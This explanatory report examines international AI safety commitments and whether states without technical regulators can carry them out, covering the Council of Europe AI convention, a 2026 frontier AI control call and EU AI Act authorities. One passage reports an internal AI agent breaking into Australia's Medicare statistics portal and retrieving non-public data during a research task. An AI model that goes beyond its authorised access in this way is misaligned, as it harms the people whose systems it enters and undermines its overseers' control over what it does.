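# International AI safety commitments in states without technical regulators

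## What international AI commitments ask of a government

International AI safety commitments are promises that governments make to one another about how they will oversee artificial intelligence. They cover testing dangerous systems, sharing information about accidents and holding developers to common standards, among other things. Most are joint statements with no legal force, though one is a treaty. Countries of every size and income level sign them. Carrying them out is a job for a technical regulator, a public body with the legal powers, specialist staff and budget to test, inspect and sanction in a technical field. Many governments have no such body for AI.

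North Macedonia signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI in May 2026. Its justice minister, Igor Filkov, told citizens that the convention would better protect their privacy and give them effective legal remedies if an AI system violated their rights. He also praised it for letting each state fit the measures to its own institutions. Meta.mk reported in *Македонија ја потпиша Рамковната конвенција на Советот на Европа за вештачка интелигенција* that the pre-ratification analysis and the alignment of national law would follow the signing. The government had therefore promised remedies before deciding which institutions would provide them. In a small state at that stage, one official in a justice or digital ministry may handle everything related to the convention, without a laboratory or inspectors.

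### The commitments that exist

As of December 2026, there is no binding global treaty on the safety of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The nearest thing is the convention that North Macedonia signed, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law. Its subject is broader than frontier safety, and most of the world's states have not signed it. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 European states that is separate from the European Union, opened it for signature in Vilnius in September 2024. The Council of Europe's *Framework Convention Marks Two Years* (2026) reports 21 signatures, from 20 states and the EU. The signatories include Andorra, San Marino and Moldova as well as the United States, Japan and the United Kingdom.

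A state that signs a treaty must not undermine its purpose, but only a party, meaning a state that has ratified or joined the treaty, must carry out the duties in the text. The Council of Europe's framework convention on AI takes effect three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three Council of Europe members, according to Computer Weekly's *UK and others sign first ‘binding’ treaty on AI and human rights*. In late October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's page *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* listed only one ratification, by the EU on 15 May. Some observers doubt that the treaty will constrain its parties very much even after it takes effect. Nick Reiners, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group quoted by Computer Weekly, pointed to its opt-in design, under which each party chooses how to cover private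 companies, and to its exemption for national security.

A political appeal with less legal force than the treaty drew far more attention. On 21 September 2026, during the UN General Assembly, the Finnish president Alexander Stubb and the Norwegian prime minister Jonas Gahr Støre launched a one-page statement, which the President of the Republic of Finland published as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). It carries 22 names from twenty countries and the European Commission. The countries include Germany, Canada and Australia as well as Kenya, Kazakhstan, South Africa and Moldova. The leaders want companies to accept mandatory testing before release and to give qualified outside evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents, and UN members to explore an international institution that could set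 standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold.

The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not join the statement, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, so the governments with the most direct control over the leading developers are largely missing. The statement is not binding, creates no agency and sets no thresholds (Hindustan Times, 2026). Importantly for states without a regulator, the leaders ask governments and regional organisations to make sure that countries in all regions "have access to scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation". The leaders are acknowledging that some of the countries expected to take part cannot yet do so on their own, but nobody has specified funding or a provider for this support.

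Declarations from the AI summits are softer still. A statement on safety testing that the UK government published from the first summit, at Bletchley Park in 2023, gave governments a growing role in outside evaluation of frontier models "developed within their countries". Most countries develop none, so this wording left most governments with nothing to test. At the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, participants supported "existing and ongoing efforts" to create AI safety institutes and supervisory bodies. A separate ministerial statement from Seoul opened by acknowledging the signatories' "different domestic capacities", but it contained a more demanding promise than the others. In it, 27 governments and the EU undertook to agree on the thresholds at which a model's risks would be unacceptable without safeguards, as covered in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 27 nations and EU to set red lines*.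 Two years later, the leaders behind the September call still referred to thresholds without defining them.

Two other texts from the autumn of 2026 are not in this ranking because they require little or nothing of third countries. In September, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, as AFP reported in *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). At the announcement, neither government explained what counts as an incident or which agency would run the channel, according to VietNamNet's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc thiết lập đường dây nóng*. In November, several companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, signed President Macron's Paris Call for AI Safety and promised shutdown mechanisms. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the call lacks means of enforcement, according to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris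 Call* (2026).

Governments will be asked to sign more AI commitments. In the General Assembly's 2026 debate, 128 of 194 statements mentioned AI, compared with five delegations four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). On 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked member states to develop a global framework for managing AI risk within a year, with independent oversight, The Times of Israel reported in *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). Agreement looks distant. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had told the Security Council in September that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". Two days after Guterres spoke, a UN committee voted 79 to 57 to approve a draft resolution on the UN's role in AI discussions, with the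 United States and the EU objecting, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). Talks on autonomous weapons had ended on 21 November with a plan to work out a possible accord by 2028 but no guarantee that it would be binding, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

Therese Kayikwamba Wagner, foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, told the Security Council that developing countries should not be mere recipients of norms they had little part in shaping, as The Straits Times reported in *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future* (2026). Who shapes the norms also matters for implementation, because negotiators from states with large ministries are likely to write duties that large ministries can perform.

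### The tasks inside a commitment

Phrases such as "strengthen oversight" cover a fair amount of ordinary administrative work. No current AI text lists all of it, but together the treaty, the September call and the summit statements imply roughly seven tasks, each requiring different staff, powers and access.

| Task | Staff | Legal powers | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass a law | Drafters with some grasp of the technology | A majority in parliament and time on its calendar | Model laws, advice from states that have legislated |
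| Name an authority | A head of office and a contact who answers | A statute or decree that assigns the job, and a budget line | Cooperation from other ministries |
| Assess systems | Machine-learning engineers, security testers, specialists in fields such as biology | Power to demand documents and testing | The model itself, computing power, the developer's own results |
| Receive incident reports | Duty officers and analysts who can verify a claim | A reporting duty on companies, with a deadline and a penalty | A channel that developers know, links to affected agencies |
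| Inspect | Inspectors and forensic investigators | Power to enter premises and seize records | Logs and data centres, often in another country |
| Sanction | Investigators and litigators | Power to fine a company or bar its product | Assets or sales within the state's reach |
| Report to the treaty body | One or two officials | Authority to collect data from other ministries | Records of all the other work |

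A government can pass a law, name a competent authority and submit a report without staff beyond its generalist civil servants. These are also the tasks that outsiders can see most easily. A competent authority is the body that a state formally names to carry out a treaty or law. Naming it may take only an afternoon, and the body holds the title even if it cannot yet do the work.

Assessment centers on capability evaluations, which test what a model can do, including dangerous things such as breaking into computer networks, before or after its release. Evaluators need deep access to the model and skills for which AI companies pay very well. The September call would give "qualified evaluators" this access, but a small state may not employ anyone who qualifies. Even if it hired such people, a developer with no office in the country could refuse them access.

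Jurisdiction limits both inspection and sanctions. A fine works on a company that has something to lose in the country that imposes it. Matthias Spielkamp of the Berlin group AlgorithmWatch criticised the September call on the grounds that a global agreement takes years to negotiate while existing European law and laws against computer intrusion go unenforced. According to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, Spielkamp wanted the EU and the US government to hold the leading providers accountable for their conduct. This is a fair point, but few governments are in a position to act on it. Kenya or Moldova may have a sound computer-crime law and still have no practical way to question an engineer in San Francisco.

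A case from Australia suggests that incident reporting is not the easiest of the specialist tasks, even though the company makes the report and the government only has to receive it. In the early hours of 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent (an AI model that carries out multi-step tasks by itself) broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, while researching medical spending. It retrieved public and non-public data, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in parliament to trace, day by day, how news of the breach travelled.

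OpenAI's security team had documented the breach internally by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past agent runs. At 2.42 am Australian time on 10 September, the company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for cybersecurity tips from the public. Staff found the email almost 36 hours later in a daily sweep of the inbox, then spent a weekend and two working days confirming that the vulnerability was real. Nine days passed after the email before the prime minister's office, the national cybersecurity coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute all knew about the breach.

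Australia is about as well equipped for this as a middle-sized country can be, yet the email sat unread. Services Australia has a round-the-clock security operations centre and penetration testers who could check OpenAI's claim, and the national signals agency joined the forensic investigation. A state without such teams might have taken much longer or dismissed the message as spam.

Yet the nine days were the smaller part of the delay. The email came 83 days after the breach, and OpenAI had already written up the incident 29 days before the email. More hiring in Australia would not have shortened those 29 days, but a legal duty to report within a fixed time, backed by a penalty that OpenAI took seriously, might have. Better monitoring could have caught the intrusion in June without any email, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would also examine why government systems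 had failed to detect it (Jose and Thomas, 2026, *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’*). The government set up a taskforce and now plans dedicated AI safety legislation for 2027.

### Capacity, its imitation and its substitutes

From here on, capacity means the staff, money, legal powers, information and equipment that a state needs to do what it promised. The definition includes information because, as the Australian case shows, even skilled analysts can do little about an incident that nobody has told them about.

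A government that lacks the capacity to carry out a commitment can still comply on paper, by having the law, strategy or named office the commitment calls for without the activity it was meant to produce. The idea of paper compliance comes from development economics, where Matt Andrews, Lant Pritchett and Michael Woolcock described "isomorphic mimicry" in *Building State Capability* (2017) and earlier papers. The term combines the biology of harmless species that look like dangerous ones with a sociological account of why organisations come to resemble each other. In their account, a weak public body copies the visible form of a successful one, such as its statute, organisation chart or procurement rules, without acquiring the ability to do the job. This works because donors and international bodies can quickly see what an agency looks like but take much longer to see how well it does its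 job. An agency that looks right keeps its funding and standing, and the pressure to perform goes away. This doesn't require dishonesty, since officials may believe, as their advisers do, that the form will bring the function in time.

Scores of national capacity do not reliably expose the problem. *From Maturity Models to Ground Truth* (Albayaydh and Flechais, 2026) examines the most widely used measure of national cybersecurity, a maturity model that assessors have applied more than 120 times in over 85 countries. Assessors score a state largely through workshops with officials, regulators, companies and civil-society groups. A government can earn a good mark on public awareness for running a campaign, regardless of how many people it reached. The paper's main case is Jordan, which has a data protection law, a cybersecurity strategy and credible institutions on paper, but where a domestic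 worker filmed by a smart camera in an Amman living room may know of no authority to complain to. The evidence comes mostly from earlier household fieldwork on privacy, checked against fifteen published country reports, so it applies to frontier AI only by analogy. But any assessment that relies on people inside institutions to vouch for them has the same weakness. The alternative is an external audit, in which outside experts assess a state's performance instead of accepting its own report, though this helps only if the auditors look beyond what the law says.

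A state that cannot build its own regulator can have the regulatory work done in other ways, most of which have been tried under older treaty regimes.

- **Reliance** is the use of another state's or body's test or approval as the basis for one's own decision. A ministry might let hospitals use a medical AI system because a larger country's regulator has cleared it. This is cheap, and it imports the larger country's blind spots, including any failure to test in local languages.
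- **Delegation** means letting an outside body carry out inspections or certification while the state keeps legal responsibility. The state still needs somebody competent enough to notice when the contractor does poor work.
- **Pooling** means that several states share one expert body instead of each building its own. Networks for joint AI testing and the World AI Cooperation Organization that China proposed in 2025 are possible vehicles for it.
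- A **scaled obligation** is a treaty duty that is lighter for states with little of the regulated activity or few resources. The 2023 testing statement had this effect without using the term, since it tied the duty to models developed at home.

These arrangements meet only some of the requirements in the table. A state can rely on foreign test results and share a laboratory with its neighbours, but it is much harder to rely on another state for the power to fine a company or for an official to monitor incoming messages.

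### Two accounts of why states break treaties

Whether any of these devices would help depends on why governments fail to keep their promises. Scholars of international law and politics have argued about this since the 1990s, and the two leading explanations imply nearly opposite policies.

*On Compliance* (1993), by Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, observes that states keep most of their treaty promises most of the time, and offers three reasons. Governments negotiate texts that suit their interests, bureaucracies tend to follow existing rules because reassessing each one every time takes a lot of effort, and officials feel some obligation to honour agreements. If this is right, deliberate cheating should be rare, and most violations should come from vague treaty language, the time societies take to adjust, and limits on what a government is able to do. Chayes and Chayes stress the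 difference between treaties that restrain the state itself and treaties that require it to regulate private conduct. A government can stop its own nuclear tests by giving an order, but it needs inspectors, data and courts to stop thousands of firms from polluting. Almost all AI commitments are of the second kind, because private companies build the models. The policy that follows is to manage compliance through clearer rules, open reporting, and money and expert help for states that lag. Sanctions have little place in this policy because they don't provide the inspectors a government lacks.

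In their reply, *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996), George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom accepted that compliance was high and enforcement rare, but argued that near-perfect compliance may show only that the treaties required little. States choose which treaties to write and which to join, and they avoid promises they expect to be burdensome. They argued that agreements should be judged by their depth, meaning how far they move states from what they would have done without them.

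A simplified version of their reasoning fits in one line. Let *g* be what a government gains by breaking a rule, *p* the chance that others find out, *s* the benefit they would then withhold each year, and *k* the number of years they would keep it up. Setting aside the discounting of future losses, the government keeps the rule only if

*g* ≤ *p* × *s* × *k*.

If, using invented figures, *p* is 0.8, *s* is 1 and *k* is 3, the right-hand side is 2.4. A government that would save 2 by breaking a shallow rule complies, and an observer sees compliance with hardly any enforcement. Under the same penalty, a government that would gain 20 by breaking a deeper rule breaks it. On this account, it is a selection error to conclude from shallow treaties that deep ones can also do without penalties, because governments have little to gain by breaking the shallow ones.

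The selection argument poses a problem for today's AI commitments. A government that endorsed the Seoul Declaration's support for "existing and ongoing efforts" to create safety institutes, and then created none, has arguably broken no promise. A full compliance score on such a text would not show whether anyone had tested a model. Opponents of the argument can reply that shallow agreements can deepen, because states that meet regularly and exchange data learn to trust stricter rules. That may happen with AI, but the move from the Seoul thresholds of 2024 to the undefined thresholds of 2026 shows little progress.

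For states without technical regulators, the two accounts are harder to separate in practice than in theory. The cost of setting up an AI office is part of *g*, since a government that never opens one saves the money. Outside funding lowers that cost and penalties make it worse to go without an office, so either could lead a government to open one. Capacity is also partly a choice. A finance ministry that pays for a national AI strategy and a summit pavilion but no engineers has chosen not to build technical capacity, even if the country's diplomats later say it lacked the means. But a state of 30,000 people, such as San Marino, could hardly staff a frontier testing laboratory under any threat.

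The explanations predict different results when conditions change. If donors pay for an office and it begins to inspect and respond to correspondence, lack of means was probably the obstacle. If the money produces only a statute and an office in name, incentives and mimicry become more likely explanations. If a credible penalty leads a poor government to act without new funds, it could have acted earlier. Nobody can make this comparison for AI commitments yet, because the one treaty is not in force and the declarations carry neither funds nor penalties. Older regimes have tried both funding and penalties, and the rules against money laundering, under which states face outside assessment and real financial consequences, offer some of the more direct evidence.

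## The Council of Europe AI convention and its smaller signatories

The Council of Europe's framework convention on AI is the only agreement in this field that would bind states on several continents. Fifteen members of the Council of Europe have signed it, eleven of which have fewer than five million inhabitants. The convention is meant to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and it addresses safety mainly through a general duty to manage the risks that AI systems pose to them. It has no rules specific to frontier models, and it applies more directly to a faulty algorithm in a benefits office than to a model that can break into computer networks.

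### What a party would have to do

The duties are strictest where governments use AI themselves. Suppose a social ministry buys software from a foreign company to pick out benefit claims for investigation. Article 3 of the treaty (Council of Europe, 2024) covers public authorities and any company acting on their behalf, so it applies here. Under Article 16, the state must have measures to identify whom the software could harm, reduce that risk, monitor the system in use and document the results. These measures must also require testing before first use "where appropriate". If the software can significantly affect people's rights, Article 14 calls for claimants to have enough information to contest a decision and an authority to complain to. Each party must also consider whether to ban or suspend some uses of AI, though it decides for itself which uses are unacceptable.

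Using little AI helps a small administration because it has few systems to assess. But the treaty scales a state's duties to the severity and probability of harm, not to the state's resources, so a poor country with a risky benefits algorithm owes its citizens the same care as a rich one. The explanatory report published with the treaty (Council of Europe, 2024) does let governments consider their economic and technological circumstances when they choose how to regulate. It also lets them adjust the paperwork for companies with little capacity to handle it, but there is no similar allowance for states with little capacity.

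Governments have far more discretion over private companies. Each party must address the risks of private AI, but it may either apply the treaty's principles and duties to companies or take "other appropriate measures", which can be voluntary, according to the explanatory report. Negotiators allowed this choice to secure American participation. According to interviews reported in Hoxtell's *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2025), the United States told the other negotiators that it could accept binding rules only on government use of AI. Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom backed the American position. The European Commission had wanted the treaty to cover companies unless a state opted out.

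When a state signs or ratifies the treaty, it must declare how it will address private companies' use of AI, and it can change the declaration later. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists declarations from only three of the 21 signatories. Norway will apply the treaty's principles and duties to companies, and the EU will do so through its own AI law. Ukraine opted for other appropriate measures, without naming any. It would still have to address the risks of a bank's credit-scoring system, for example, but could do so through guidance or an industry code, without applying the treaty's rules on testing and complaints to the bank. Companies working for the state would still come under the treaty in full. Ukraine's choice is consistent with an Odessa Journal (2025) report that its digital ministry presented the treaty at home as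 a set of principles for AI in the public sector.

There are also three exemptions. A party need not apply the treaty to AI activities that protect its national security interests, although these must still respect international law. The treaty does not cover national defence. It also does not cover research on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with people's rights. Hoxtell reports that American officials wanted the treaty to cover national security, so that governments with poor human-rights records would find it hard to join, but that the EU's member states had insisted on keeping security out of their own AI law and the Commission had no mandate to accept its inclusion in the treaty.

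For frontier safety, the research exemption may matter more, because developers run powerful models internally before releasing them. The agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal was internal. If Australia and the United States were both parties, their lawyers could dispute whether its work was exempt research or testing that endangered rights.

The heaviest duty for a state without a technical regulator is in Article 26. Each party must establish or designate at least one mechanism to oversee compliance, and must ensure that it works independently and has the "necessary powers, expertise and resources". Finding an independent body is easy under the explanatory report, which is not an authoritative interpretation. A government can give the job to an existing body, such as a data protection authority, and even a unit inside a government department can count as independent if it keeps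 enough distance from those it oversees. But the report also lists technical knowledge among the things the body must have, so a state that gave the job to its ombudsman would be in breach if nobody in that office could interpret a test result.

Few of the duties carry a date.

| Duty | Deadline | What the treaty leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Declare an approach to private companies (Article 3) | On signing or ratifying | Which approach, and which measures |
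| Manage risks and impacts (Article 16) | None | Methods, risk categories, when testing is appropriate |
| Adopt rules of procedure for the Conference of the Parties (Article 23) | Twelve months after the treaty takes effect | Nearly everything about how follow-up works |
| Report on implementation (Article 24) | Two years after becoming a party, then "periodically" | Format and later intervals |
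| Cooperate and exchange information (Article 25) | None | The form and amount of any help |
| Have an effective oversight mechanism (Article 26) | None | Which body, its size and its budget |

The treaty has no transition period, so any duty without a deadline legally binds a state from the day it becomes a party. Unlike the World Trade Organization's agreement on customs procedures, the treaty does not let states choose their own deadlines. In practice, a government first has to account for itself in its two-year report to the Conference of the Parties, the meeting of all states bound by the treaty. The Conference can recommend interpretations and help to settle disputes, but it cannot impose penalties. It has no fixed timetable. The Council's Secretary General convenes it "whenever necessary", or when a majority of the parties or the Council's Committee of Ministers requests a meeting.

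### Twenty-one signatures and one ratification

Albania became the convention's 21st signatory on 15 June 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). Only the EU has ratified it so far, which it did a month earlier at a ministerial session in Chișinău, Moldova, according to a separate Council of Europe notice (2026).

The treaty still lacks four of the five ratifications it needs. Three of the five must come from Council of Europe member states, so the EU's ratification does not count towards those three. Four small countries, such as Moldova, Albania, Andorra and San Marino, could supply all the missing ratifications.

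If the fifth ratification arrived on 10 January 2027, for example, the treaty would take effect on 1 May 2027, the first day of the month after the three-month waiting period ends. The parties would have until about 1 May 2028 to agree on rules of procedure, and the first five parties' reports would be due by about 1 May 2029. Even on this quick schedule, the first reports would be due nearly five years after the treaty opened for signature.

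Some websites wrongly state that the treaty is already in force. An August 2025 update to *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* (Werner, 2024) gives 1 November 2025 as the date of entry into force and lists Britain, France and Norway among the countries that have ratified it. Britain and Norway have only signed, and France has not signed in its own name because the EU signed on behalf of its 27 members.

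For now, only Council of Europe members, the EU and the eleven other states that took part in the negotiations, such as Uruguay, Costa Rica and Peru, can sign the treaty. Any other state must wait until the treaty is in force and then needs an invitation, which requires the unanimous consent of the parties. Ghana, Cameroon and Ecuador therefore cannot join yet, though Hoxtell reports that they were among the countries interested in becoming observers in the Council's AI committee.

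### Who would do the work

In Moldova, at least two ministries could claim responsibility for carrying out the convention. Veronica Mihailov-Moraru, then justice minister, signed it in Vilnius, according to IPN's *Moldova signs Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*. But the Ministry of Economic Development and Digitalization handles digital legislation, and its minister, Eugen Osmochescu, has been bringing that legislation into line with European standards, Radio Moldova reported. Moldova also expects to adopt the EU's AI law when it joins the Union, according to Moldpres' *Moldova signs Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The officials who would carry out the convention will probably also be preparing for the EU law, which is much more detailed, so they have a good reason to wait and do the work for both together.

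On the day the EU ratified the AI treaty in Chișinău, the Moldovan government ratified a different one, the update to the Council of Europe's data protection convention, according to the Council's *Republic of Moldova Becomes the 34th State to Ratify the Convention 108+* (2026). Moldova had been a party to the original convention since 2008, so its officials had 18 years of practice with the subject. This is only one case, but it suggests that states ratify treaties more easily when they already know the work involved.

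Bosnia and Herzegovina became the 18th signatory in December 2025, according to CADE's *Bosnia and Herzegovina signs Council of Europe’s AI Framework Convention* (2025). Its central administration is thin, and two largely self-governing entities hold most government powers. Article 33 lets a federal state make a reservation so that its duties under the treaty respect its internal division of powers, as long as the treaty still binds the central government. The central government must then tell the regional authorities about the provisions that concern them and encourage them to act. Bosnia and Herzegovina signed without this reservation but could still make it when it ratifies, if it counts as a federal state. Without the reservation, its central government would be answerable at the Council of Europe for offices it does not control.

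Uruguay would also have to help fund the Conference of the Parties. The Council of Europe's ordinary budget covers its members' participation, but a party from outside the Council must contribute its own share. The treaty does not set the amount, which Uruguay would have to negotiate with the Committee of Ministers.

The Council's main practical help is a method called HUDERIA, short for the Human Rights, Democracy and Rule of Law Impact Assessment. The Council developed it with the Alan Turing Institute, a British research body for data science and AI. An official who follows it examines how an AI system could affect people's rights and democratic institutions, records the risks and plans how to reduce them. The method is not binding, and states that have not signed the treaty may also use it. According to Hoxtell, some smaller members have already asked the Council for guidance on applying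 it.

Training is modest in scale. A HUDERIA Academy in June 2025 had 100 participants from 30 countries, including some from companies. According to fundsforNGOs, the Council advertised an English-language version in 2026 for 40 people from 20 local and regional authorities, with one elected official and one staff member from each. This may be enough to teach a town hall what to ask a software supplier, but an office without engineers would still have to trust the supplier's answers.

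The treaty has no fund. Article 25 encourages parties to assist states that have not joined, but the explanatory report notes that such support does "not necessarily imply financial assistance". The Council of Europe has financial problems, which the expulsion of Russia made worse, and Hoxtell doubts whether funding for the academy will last. A new committee on digital technologies took charge of the treaty in January 2026 and will keep that role until the Conference of the Parties exists, according to the Council's *New Committee Established*. Small states can raise difficulties there, but the committee does not pay for staff in their ministries.

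### The dispute over loose wording

Critics think the treaty demands too little to change much. *The Artificial Intelligence Framework Convention*, from the London barristers' chambers Doughty Street, describes the treaty's wording as largely encouragement, without precisely defined legal rights. AlgorithmWatch warned during the negotiations that leaving companies out could reduce it to symbolic law. The international lawyer Mujib Jimoh calls it "expressive hard law", according to Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), meaning that it is binding in form but for now works mostly as a signal, and that governments earn a reputation for supporting rights as soon as they sign.

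The main reply is that a stricter text would have kept out states with weak administrations. Hoxtell argues that the treaty may suit countries with no experience of regulating AI, because it offers them guidance and legitimacy without a heavy administrative burden. Many of the negotiators wanted wide participation, and the European Commission and several EU governments, including those of Germany, France, Estonia and Romania, put it ahead of an ambitious text. This was an easy concession for them because EU law would bind them to stricter rules anyway.

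The record so far supports only half of the reply. Many small states have signed, but none has ratified, and the only ratification came from the signatory that already had the most detailed AI law. If light duties were enough to bring in states with weak administrations, one might have expected at least one of them to ratify by now. But two years is not long for a Council of Europe treaty. The Council adopted its data protection update in 2018, and in May 2026 that treaty still lacked the ratifications it needed.

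The delay also gives some reason to doubt that the treaty is empty, since ratifying an empty treaty should take only parliamentary time. Portfolio suggests that some governments hesitate because the Conference of the Parties could gradually build shared expectations and narrow their freedom to regulate, perhaps while competitors stay outside. A government with that worry thinks the treaty might one day have an effect. But a state already praised for signing has less reason to hurry to ratify, so the delay also fits Jimoh's account. Ratification numbers alone therefore cannot settle whether the treaty is empty.

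Judging by the convention's text, the critics are mostly right about private companies, since a state can meet its duty with voluntary measures of its own choosing. They overstate their case on the public sector, where the convention requires a complaints route, documented risk management and an overseer with adequate resources. Many governments do not meet these requirements for AI today. The flexible wording makes the duties easier for weak administrations to accept but not much cheaper to perform, because experts cost the same however an article is worded. Hoxtell expects that some smaller states will lack the resources for effective oversight bodies and that some larger ones will do the minimum.

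Whether anyone would notice an oversight body that exists only in name depends on the reporting format, which does not exist yet. If the format requires each party to state how many people its oversight body employs, what they are trained in and how many complaints they handled, such a body will be easy to spot. If it requires only a list of laws and institutions, a state could appear to comply without a working body. The first parties will adopt the rules behind the format by consensus, so a small state that ratifies early could block a demanding version that it would be among the first to fill in.

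## The European Union's missed deadline for national AI authorities

The Council of Europe's convention sets no date by which a party must have its oversight body, but the EU, the only signatory to have ratified it, set one in its own AI Act. The Act, in force since August 2024, gave the 27 member states until 2 August 2025 to name the authorities that would enforce it at home. Most missed the deadline, and sixteen had still not finished naming them in November 2026. This is the best-documented attempt so far to create AI regulators in many countries on one timetable. Conditions were favourable because the World Bank classes every member state as a high-income country, the duty was binding, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, can take a late government to court.

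### Two authorities and the means to run them

The Act bans a few uses of AI and places heavy demands on high-risk systems, such as software for hiring staff or managing migration. Each state needs two kinds of authority to enforce these rules. One is the notifying authority, which works before a system goes on sale. It delegates the assessment of high-risk systems to outside bodies, which it approves and monitors, as Marcelin (2026) explains in *Enforcement of the AI Act*.

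A market surveillance authority takes over once a system is on the market. It can obtain documents, data sets and source code, request corrections and impose fines, and anyone may complain to it, according to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*. A state with several such authorities must choose one as its single point of contact for the public and for other governments.

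Governments did not have to create new agencies, because *Recital 153* in the Act's preamble (European Commission) allows "any kind of public entity" to do the work. But *Who Oversees AI in the EU* (Pinto, 2025) notes that Article 70 requires states not only to name authorities but also to give them "adequate technical, financial and human resources" and the infrastructure to do the job.

Five weeks before the deadline, Roberto Viola, the head of the Commission's digital department, reminded every government of these duties in a letter titled *National implementation of the Artificial Intelligence Act* (European Commission, 2025). He asked for the names of the authorities, the national rules on fines, and a report on each authority's staff and money, including whether they were adequate. He also told governments what to send if their law was not ready, including an expected adoption date,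 so the Commission was evidently preparing for some to be late.

### Counting the late states

In late July 2025, Pinto found that 13 EU member states had announced no national AI authority and 21 had not sent their parliaments a bill to appoint one. Only Denmark and Lithuania completed the legal steps in time. The 14 states with known plans included Bulgaria, where the plan was a minor party's proposal, and Germany, where it was an unofficial draft from before an election.

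By March 2026, the Commission's public list of contact points had eight of a possible 27 entries, according to Marcelin. The Commission marks three entries in an eight-name version of the list, Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain, as awaiting final adoption. On 17 June the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that tracks the Act, counted nine states with both authorities in place. Twelve more had a bill, an announcement or one of the two authorities, and six had appointed nobody.

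In November, EU leaders were preparing to meet in Dublin to discuss AI safety and competitiveness. Fifteen months after the deadline, sixteen of their governments had still not finished choosing national AI authorities, the Greek business site ot.gr reported. Six had chosen none, and the Commission confirmed that the other ten had made only provisional decisions. The remaining eleven member states had therefore finished.

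The June and November counts both put six states in the bottom group, but only Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria and Croatia appear in both. The records disagree most about these states:

| State | Future of Life Institute, June 2026 | European Commission list with eight names | ot.gr, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungary | Complete, by government decree | Blank | No body |
| Slovakia | Partial, with a draft law | Blank | No body |
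| Estonia | None | Blank | Not among the six without a body |
| Greece | None, draft law expected | Blank | Not among the six without a body |
| Latvia | Partial, with a ministry report | Listed as final | Not among the six without a body |
| Slovenia | Complete, by law | Listed as pending | Not among the six without a body |

Much of the disagreement comes from what each organisation counts. The Future of Life Institute looks at national laws and proposals, whereas the Commission lists contact points that governments have notified, once it has considered the notifications. Denmark's law took effect on the day of the deadline, but Denmark is missing from the Commission's list of eight names. *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act* (Cabas Arráiz, 2026) found other authorities in national legal texts that were missing from the Commission's sites, and attributed this to administrative delay. Slovakia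 probably dropped a category because the institute gives credit for a draft law and the November count does not. Greece and Estonia may have moved up because they told the Commission of a provisional choice.

Delay is a weaker explanation for Hungary. In 2024 its government resolved to give every role under the Act to an unnamed "Organisation", according to Pinto. A 2025 decree appointed the enterprise development minister and the national accreditation authority. That decree was at least ten months old when the press reported that Hungary had no authority. Perhaps the government never sent a valid notification, or the appointment lapsed after June. One list is not enough evidence to conclude either that Hungary has finished appointing its authorities or that it has none.

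### Small states finished first

Cyprus, Malta and Lithuania all had both authorities by June 2026. Germany, France and the Netherlands had only draft laws, and the Dutch government did not publish its draft until April. Overall, seven of the twelve member states with about six million people or fewer had both authorities by the institute's count, compared with two of the fifteen larger ones, Italy and Hungary. Wealth made no obvious difference. Austria and Belgium, among the richer members, had appointed neither authority, and nor had Bulgaria, one of the poorest.

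Pinto attributes the delay to three causes other than a shortage of means, which would be expected to slow small and poor states most. In France, officials reportedly spent months dividing powers among rival authorities. Luxembourg's government had sent parliament a bill in good time, but legislators were still reviewing it at the deadline. In Germany, an early election slowed the work. A small government may have fewer agencies competing for the role, and the legal route also matters. Ireland appointed its authorities by statutory instrument, a kind of order a minister can make without a full act of parliament, while Germany's law had to pass two chambers. But some small states were slow too. Croatia and Estonia were among the slowest, and Luxembourg's bill of December 2024 was still pending in June 2026.

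These results are weak evidence of whether small states can enforce the Act, because naming an authority requires no specialist staff. By November 2024, states also had to complete the even easier task of listing the existing bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies and data protection offices. These bodies would gain the power to request documents about high-risk AI. Italy was still missing from the list in August 2025, but all 27 states had complied by June 2026.

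### One agency, many agencies or a new one

Cyprus chose the simplest arrangement, making its Commissioner of Communications the notifying authority, market surveillance authority and contact point. Lithuania did something similar. Its communications regulator supervises the market, and its Innovation Agency approves assessors. These arrangements leave ministries little to negotiate, but a regulator used to overseeing telephone networks must also learn about hiring software and exam grading.

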